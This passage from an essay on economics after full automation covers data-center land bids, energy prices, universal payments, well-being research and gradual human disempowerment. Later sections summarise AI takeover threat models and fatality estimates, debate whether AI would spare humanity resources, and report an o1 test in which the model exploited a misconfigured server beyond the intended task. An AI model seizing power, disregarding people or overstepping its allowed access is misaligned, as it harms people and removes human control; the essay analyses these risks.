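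Governments also make land scarce. *The Impact of Supply Constraints on House Prices in England* (Hilber and Vermeulen 2016) compared 353 local planning authorities between 1974 and 2008. When local earnings rose, house prices rose considerably more in areas with stricter planning rules. A physical shortage of land mattered mainly in highly urban areas. American builders have adapted to expensive land partly by using less of it. Of the houses they started without a buyer in 2025, 64% were on lots smaller than a fifth of an acre, up from 48% in 2005, according to the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB 2026).

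### Which places machines would want

Data centers need electricity, cooling and fast connections, and their developers pay very high prices for land that has all three. In November 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $700 million for about 189 acres in Prince William County, Virginia. The home builder Stanley Martin had bought a larger site that included this land a few years earlier for just over $50 million, as Parker (2026) reports in *Big Tech Is Buying Up America's Land—and Home Builders Can't Compete*. That same month, an investor paid $615 million for 97 acres in neighboring Loudoun County, or $6.3 million an acre. The seller had assembled the land for about $57 million, mostly in 2021, according to Inman (2026).

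The median price of land in Loudoun County is only about $125,000 an acre, according to NAHB's *Servers Over Shelter*, though that figure includes plots without permits or enough power. The Montana pasture that Trammell compares with the price of a house costs about $1,000 an acre, so the price of one acre of data center land in Loudoun would buy more than 6,000 acres there. Developers are clearly paying for something other than space, and Northern Virginia has a growing power system and a dense network of fiber-optic cable from the dot-com boom.

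Data centers can also be built where few people live. Amazon paid about $270 million for 985 acres in rural Georgia that had sold for less than $3.5 million in 2023, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026). The land was in an industrial park where a data center would face few obstacles, so Amazon was probably paying partly for permission to build. Mines have even less choice, since they have to be where the ore is.

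Very fast minds might prefer to live close together. A signal takes about half a millisecond to travel 100 kilometers through a fiber-optic cable, which would feel like half a second to an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed. At 1,000 kilometers, a reply would seem to take ten seconds. These delays are a good reason for emulations to live in dense cities, as Hanson describes, but the cities don't have to be where human cities already are, and might do better beside a cold river and a large power station.

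For now, competition for land is strongest at the edges of growing cities, where builders and data centers both want open sites near existing infrastructure. In a Chicago suburb, a developer bought a subdivision of 55 homes for nearly $1 million each and demolished them. Virginia's legislative auditors found that data centers accounted for 20 to 30% of land development in Loudoun and Prince William Counties between 2013 and 2021, and that some of this land would probably have gone to housing otherwise. Steve Alloy, who runs the homebuilder Stanley Martin, said there is "very little overlap" between the land that housing and data centers need. Neither he nor the National Association of Home Builders is neutral, since he had just sold a site to Amazon and the association represents builders who lose such auctions. The evidence for a serious effect on housing is stronger locally than nationally,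 because high interest rates have also held back home building across the country.

Competition for electricity affects a wider area than competition for land. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, pays power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks. Its main auction price rose from $29 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $329 for the year beginning in June 2026, and its independent market monitor attributed much of the increase to data centers. A household that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak accounts for about $360 a year of these payments at the new price, up from about $30. New power stations could bring the price down, but they take years to build.

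### How the bidding could reach food and heat

A family can do without a sea view, but not without food or heating. If machines used enough land and energy, food and heating could become more expensive even while manufactured goods became almost free.

Suppose an acre of farmland grows $1,000 worth of food a year, and the farmer pays $200 in rent and $800 for seed, fertilizer, fuel and machinery. The farmer in Ma's article turned down $60,000 an acre, which at a 5% return is equivalent to a rent of $3,000 a year. If all farmers had to pay that rent, and automation halved their other costs to $400, the same food would cost $3,400. A family of four that now spends $10,000 a year on food would need about $34,000 for the same meals, more than the $30,000 it receives in public payments.

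Today's data centers are very far from causing a sharp rise in food prices. They need only a tiny fraction of all farmland, and as long as most farmers pay the old rent, competition among them keeps food prices down. Prices would rise sharply only if solar panels, factories and computers spread over so much land that farmers had to outbid machines nearly everywhere. Growing food in stacked indoor farms would need much less land, but it would take a lot of electricity, which the machines would also need.

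Heating a home with 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year costs $1,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and $5,000 at 50 cents. New power plants would eventually bring the price back down, unless sites or fuel ran short. The same bids for energy could also raise the price of food, because fertilizer takes a great deal of energy to make.

A family that owned a share of all assets would get some of this money back through the higher rent on farmland and energy sites, but a family living on a fixed public payment would get none. Governments could raise the payment in line with food and heating prices, but that alone would not produce more food or heat if the land and energy went to machines. Governments might have to reserve some land and energy for people.

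### Keeping places for people

Remote land is plentiful, and people without jobs would have less reason to live near a city. Robots could build roads and railways cheaply, and a comfortable self-driving car would make a two-hour journey less tiresome. The flat land prices before 1950 are good evidence that better transport can offset rising demand for land for a long time. This could give nearly everyone enough space for a pleasant house, but it would not create more historic city centers or warm beaches. It would also stop working if machines eventually needed the remote land.

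Zoning could keep machines out of the places people value. A rule that only people may live on the bay would have the same effect as AI systems losing interest in it, so people would keep all 1,000 houses. Parker describes several places where residents have already demanded such limits. Loudoun County now requires its board to approve every new data center. In Hanover County, near Richmond, the planning commission almost unanimously rejected a campus of ten data centers, although the developer's lawyer said the campus could bring in property taxes worth up to 6% of the county's annual budget. Jeanine Lawson, a supervisor in Prince William County who had supported dozens of data centers, concluded that voters would "rather have homes than data" after she lost a countywide election in 2023.

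These cases show that voters can win against much richer bidders, at least while elections still decide what local governments do. But the bidders can try to influence those governments. Donors connected to data centers made some of the largest contributions to members of Prince William County's board in 2025. Zoning tends to keep out people as well as machines. Before rejecting the data centers, residents in Hanover County blocked 900 new homes on the same land. And even if a law reserved the bay for people, the richest people could outbid everyone else for it.

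Virtual places avoid the shortage of land. A headset could show any number of people the same view of Sydney Harbour, and each extra copy would need only a little computing. This might satisfy many people who want the scenery, but it works less well for those who value being among a select few. Hirsch's son Donald, writing in the University of Ferrara's biographical notes, gives the example of MIT, which put its course materials online for everyone but stressed that reading them was not the same as an MIT education. Students went on paying large fees to study there.

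People will not necessarily spend a growing share of their income on status as they get richer. Hirsch expected them to, since they would already have plenty of material goods. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a reply to him, points out that competition also makes status more expensive, which could cancel out the effect. Someone who has to spend $1 million instead of $10,000 to impress the neighbors may decide to spend the money on something else.

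People could also compete in many separate rankings. If 10,000 people care about who is richest, only one can come first, but if they join 1,000 clubs of ten and care mainly about chess, singing or growing tomatoes, there can be 1,000 winners. This would help people who care about rank, though it would do less for people who need land, and it works only if members don't mind how they compare with people outside the club. Ben Thompson recalls in Stratechery that taking a flight at about the age of ten gave him status in his small Wisconsin town, because many of his friends had never flown. Now a child there can open Instagram and see strangers on private jets. Winners also need an audience, and if everyone belongs to 50 clubs, few people will have time to notice who won.

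## Whether a tiny fraction of output would be enough

A comfortable life depends mostly on things that machines could make in far greater quantity, not on scarce goods such as a view of Sydney Harbour. A very small fraction of a large enough economy might therefore pay for everybody. The world had about 8.2 billion people in July 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026), so paying each of them $100,000 a year would cost about $820 trillion. That is about six and a half times the world output that the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* projects for 2026, which is about $126 trillion at market exchange rates.

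If output grew a thousandfold, the same payments would be 0.65% of it. That growth would take about 270 years at the 2.6% a year that the IMF projects for 2026, or 15 years if output doubled every 18 months, as in Hanson's 2001 model.

A more modest target, giving everyone in the world the $20,000 per person that the family of four lives on, is much closer. It would cost $164 trillion, or about 74% of world output, which the IMF puts at $223 trillion after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries. The world couldn't pay that now, because much of its output goes into new buildings, machines and public services. If output grew tenfold, the payments would take only about 7% of it.

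### If prices rise with output

These percentages assume that $100,000 will still buy what it buys today. Suppose a woman lives on $15,000 a year, roughly each person's share if world output were divided equally. She spends $12,000 on things that machines can make more of and $3,000 on things that depend on scarce land and energy. Output then grows a thousandfold, and only the scarce things rise in price.

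| Price of scarce things | Yearly cost of the same life | Share of world output if everyone lives this way |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $15,000 | 0.1% |
| × 30 | $102,000 | 0.7% |
| × 100 | $312,000 | 2% |
| × 1,000 | $3 million | 20% |

A payment of $100,000 makes her rich in the first row and falls just short in the second. In the last row it lasts 12 days. Growth makes the machine-made part of her budget trivial, but it doesn't reduce the share of output she needs for things whose prices rise as fast as the economy grows.

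Prices would rise that far only if machines bid for the same land and energy as people, as in the auction for houses on the bay. The slow rise of American rents offers little reassurance, because nearly all the bidders were human. The case in the last row is most dangerous for people who live on a fixed payment and own no land.

### The sum in watts and hectares

Counting physical resources avoids guessing future prices. A human body runs on about 100 watts. A good life takes much more, and Americans each use roughly 10,000 watts of fuel and electricity combined. The table compares these needs with what the Sun provides.

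| | Power in terawatts (trillions of watts) | Part of the sunlight reaching Earth | Part of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food energy for 8.2 billion people | 0.8 | 0.0005% | 1 in 470 trillion |
| All the energy the world uses now | 20 | 0.01% | 1 in 19 trillion |
| Everyone using as much as an American | 82 | 0.05% | 1 in 4.7 trillion |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 | 100% | 1 in 2.2 billion |

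Materials are also plentiful. Ten tonnes of steel for every person would take less than a ten-millionth of the iron in the Earth's crust, and people could recycle the steel.

Land is much scarcer. Farms and pasture already cover more than a third of the world's land outside Antarctica. If solar farms yield an average of 20 watts per square meter, supplying everyone with as much energy as an American uses would take about another 3% of that land. The tiny share of the Solar System that people need therefore includes a large part of the Earth's surface.

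Machines could ruin the Earth for people without running short of anything themselves. If they used a thousand times as much energy as the world uses today and got it from nuclear fusion, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by 10°C or more. They could do the same work in space, but they would need a reason to move there.

### How far charity would go

Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, has estimated how much American billionaires' wealth would have to grow for them to end poverty abroad by giving 1% of it to foreigners. It would have to double 16 times, growing about 70,000-fold, for the gifts to provide every person on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000. At a 5% return, each person would then have $25,000 a year.

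Laine's figures imply that American billionaires now own about $6 trillion. Sixteen doublings would take 16 months if wealth doubled every month, and about 375 years at 3% a year. He measures wealth by how much of what people need it can buy, so a fortune that doubled while food and land prices also doubled would not count as having grown. He also assumes that enough of the owners care about people in other countries.

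Growth can make up for a low level of generosity, as long as the billionaires give something. If they gave only a hundredth as large a share of their wealth, fewer than seven extra doublings of that wealth would make up the difference.

### Whether AI would spare a little sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the same point to AI in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, arguing against the view that superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the rest of the Solar System is so large. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap so that sunlight still reached Earth would reduce the energy it collected by about one part in 2.2 billion. The same fraction of French luxury-goods executive Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault won't give you $77 just because he can afford it, and Yudkowsky expects that an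 AI that doesn't care about people likewise wouldn't leave the gap.

Trade wouldn't necessarily save people either. Yudkowsky's example is the European settlers in America, who could get more out of Native Americans' land than out of trading with them.

He also doubts that AI systems would settle for a few gigawatts. An AI that keeps trying until it solves a hard problem is worth more to its developer than one that gives up easily, so companies will keep building persistent systems. In a 2024 security test, the software that OpenAI's o1 model had to break into failed to start. The model found a misconfigured server, started the software itself and got it to print the answer. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence on an assigned task, but weaker evidence that a system would seek all the energy it could get.

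The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, adds some practical difficulties in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* The gap in the solar collectors would have to follow Earth around its orbit, and the AI would have to aim the collectors' waste heat away from the planet. An AI would also start out on Earth, where the oceans could cool its computers, and limiting damage to the planet would delay its expansion while distant galaxies moved out of reach.

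*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even very slight concern for people could be enough. The notes put the chance of such concern at about 85%. If the AI does have it, they give about a 20% chance that it fails to protect people anyway, which might happen because the AI is impatient, because rival AI systems are racing one another, or because the AI never gets around to such a minor priority. Together, these guesses leave roughly a 70% chance that slight concern exists and is enough.

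These numbers apply to a world where AI systems have already seized power, so they are not very comforting. In that case, Redwood Research still expects about half of all people to die, partly because the takeover itself could kill many, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. It describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. One commenter accepts much of the reasoning but gives only a 10 to 15% chance that AI systems would care about people even a little.

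Yudkowsky and Redwood Research disagree about how likely an AI is to want people to live. Both think that sparing people would take only a small share of an AI's resources, and both expect an AI with no reason to spare them to let them die. Yudkowsky grants that an AI that wanted people to live could support them on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

People, the only example so far of minds at this level, care a little about weaker creatures, which is one reason for hope. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that people probably wouldn't let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out if they came across one, and that AI systems trained on human writing might pick up a similar attitude. But an AI that cares slightly about people isn't guaranteed to keep them alive. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the AI would have to prefer this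 to everything else it could do with 800 gigawatts. For example, an AI that likes human happiness might get more of it per watt from simulated people who are always cheerful.

### A gift or a property right

An AI might leave a gap in its solar collectors out of kindness, so that sunlight could still reach Earth. If people had a legal right to that sunlight, the AI would be obliged to leave the gap. The right would protect people even from an AI that didn't care about them, as long as the AI stood to lose something by breaking the law.

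Respecting people's property could cost AI systems very little. By the earlier calculation about robbery, AI systems would lose on average by robbing people of a billionth of all wealth if this raised their own risk of losing everything by just over one in a billion. But if AI systems regarded people as a special case, robbing them could add no risk at all, and even a billionth would then be worth taking.

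Ownership would also let people decide what happens to their property, instead of depending on what an AI chose to give them. Redwood Research notes that an AI with only slight concern for people might destroy the biosphere and keep them in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, which could take as little as a trillionth of its resources. If people owned the Earth and the AI respected their ownership, they could refuse both.

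Laine's recipients can invest their $500,000 gift and no longer depend on the donors, who could stop a yearly payment at any time. Barnett and colleagues expect even small holdings of capital to be enough for a comfortable retirement after full automation, but accept that people who own next to nothing might starve. A human share that starts at a billionth could keep shrinking without harming people, as long as their wealth doesn't fall in absolute terms.

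### What more money does for people

Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analyzed about 450,000 responses to a daily survey of Americans in 2010. People's ratings of their lives kept rising with income, but their day-to-day mood stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that mood kept improving well above that level, using a phone app that asked 33,391 employed American adults how they felt at random moments. He and Kahneman then reanalyzed the app data, with Barbara Mellers as mediator. In 2023 they reported that mood leveled off only among the least happy fifth of people, at around $100,000.

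In these data, well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so going from $20,000 to $40,000 raises it about as much as going from $200,000 to $400,000. The second increase takes ten times as many dollars. Nobody knows whether the pattern continues at incomes a thousand times higher.

Surveys like these can't prove that money causes happiness, because being cheerful may also help people earn more. Lotteries are a better test because the winners are random. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. They reported in 2020 that an extra $100,000 in winnings raised life satisfaction by about 0.04 standard deviations, a small effect that showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and statistically uncertain.

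Other people's incomes also matter. Erzo Luttmer found in 2005 that when Americans' neighbors earned more, their own happiness fell about as much as if their income had dropped by a similar amount. Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that the happiness gap between richer and poorer Norwegians widened by 29% after tax records became easy to search online in 2001, which let people look up what their neighbors and colleagues earned. If everyone became ten times as rich together, these comparisons would cancel out part of the gain in happiness. People might not compare themselves with AI systems, in which case other people's wealth would bother them more than humanity's tiny share of output.

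### Living without work

People who lose their jobs become much less happy, and the lost wages explain only part of the drop. Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years and reported in 2004 that life satisfaction fell when people became unemployed and didn't fully recover even after they found new jobs.

The harm may come partly from failing to do what others expect. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although their daily lives hardly changed. They still had no job, but nobody expected them to have one any longer. This is encouraging for rentiers, because after full automation nobody would expect anyone to work.

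An experiment in Bangladesh points the other way. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) divided 745 Rohingya refugees into three groups. One received a weekly payment, another received the same amount for work, and the third was a control group. Work improved well-being much more than cash alone, and 66% of the workers were willing to keep working temporarily without pay. But people in a refugee camp have very little else to do, so the benefit of work might be much smaller for a family that can afford to travel or study.

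A little work may provide most of the mental health benefit of a job. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) studied about 70,000 British adults and found that moving from no job into one of up to eight hours a week was linked to a 30% lower risk of mental health problems. Longer hours brought no further improvement. The study didn't assign jobs at random, so some people may have found work because their health was already improving. But if the result is right, clubs, volunteering or care for relatives might provide much of the same benefit, provided people feel needed.

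There is little direct evidence on living from unearned income, and no experiment has given a whole society enough to live on permanently. In an American experiment that Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group received $50 a month. Those who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less and spent more time on leisure. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement had faded by the second. The payments were temporary and too small to replace most wages, and the people around the recipients still worked.

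### Comfort without influence

People might lose something important even if they remained happy. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that devotes almost all its activity to building computers and running calculations that people can't understand, for purposes that don't matter to them. They would consider this an enormous loss even if nobody's living standards fell, because people could no longer direct resources toward their own goals. Laine similarly worries about a society where everyone is comfortable but nobody born without property can rise by starting a company or a political movement, as some people do today.

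*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025), an essay on Beren Millidge's blog, accepts that losing control would be very bad for humanity as a whole, but argues that most individuals might hardly notice because they already have almost no influence over the economy or the state. If 8.2 billion people shared control of the world equally, each would have one part in 8.2 billion. If humanity's share then fell to 1%, each would have one part in 820 billion, and neither share would let anyone change a law.

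People benefit from influence they never use themselves. A patient who has never written to a politician still gets safer medicines because many voters want them. If people directed only 1% of the economy, companies and governments would have much less reason to care what they wanted. The studies of income and happiness can't show how much someone would miss influence for its own sake, apart from what it brings, because nobody in them lived in a society that people had stopped running.

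### Whether a falling share has to be bad

Barnett doubts that people should mind losing their share if they lose it peacefully. In a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he points out that the aristocracy lost influence during industrialization and that people generally don't regret this. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he argues that AI systems will probably be conscious and share human social and moral concepts, even if their goals differ from ours. He would be happy to give them some control of the future, just as he would give it to human children who don't share all his values. He thinks favoring human values over AI values is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view.

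The comparison with the aristocracy is only partly reassuring. Aristocrats who lost their estates could still work for a living, but rentiers after full automation could not. The people who gained from the aristocracy's decline were human beings whose lives visibly improved, whereas nobody knows whether an AI system can benefit from anything. People can also be more comfortable with children than with AI systems, since children inherit much of their parents' nature and most love their parents.

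How bad a tiny share would be also depends on what you value. A billionth of all resources could be plenty if you care mainly about the people alive today and their descendants. But if you also care about how many good lives the universe eventually contains, losing the rest could be a disaster, because the Sun's output could support nearly five trillion times as many people as are alive now, at 10,000 watts each. Barnett could reply that AI systems would use that energy for good lives of their own, but they would have no such lives if they turned out not to be conscious.
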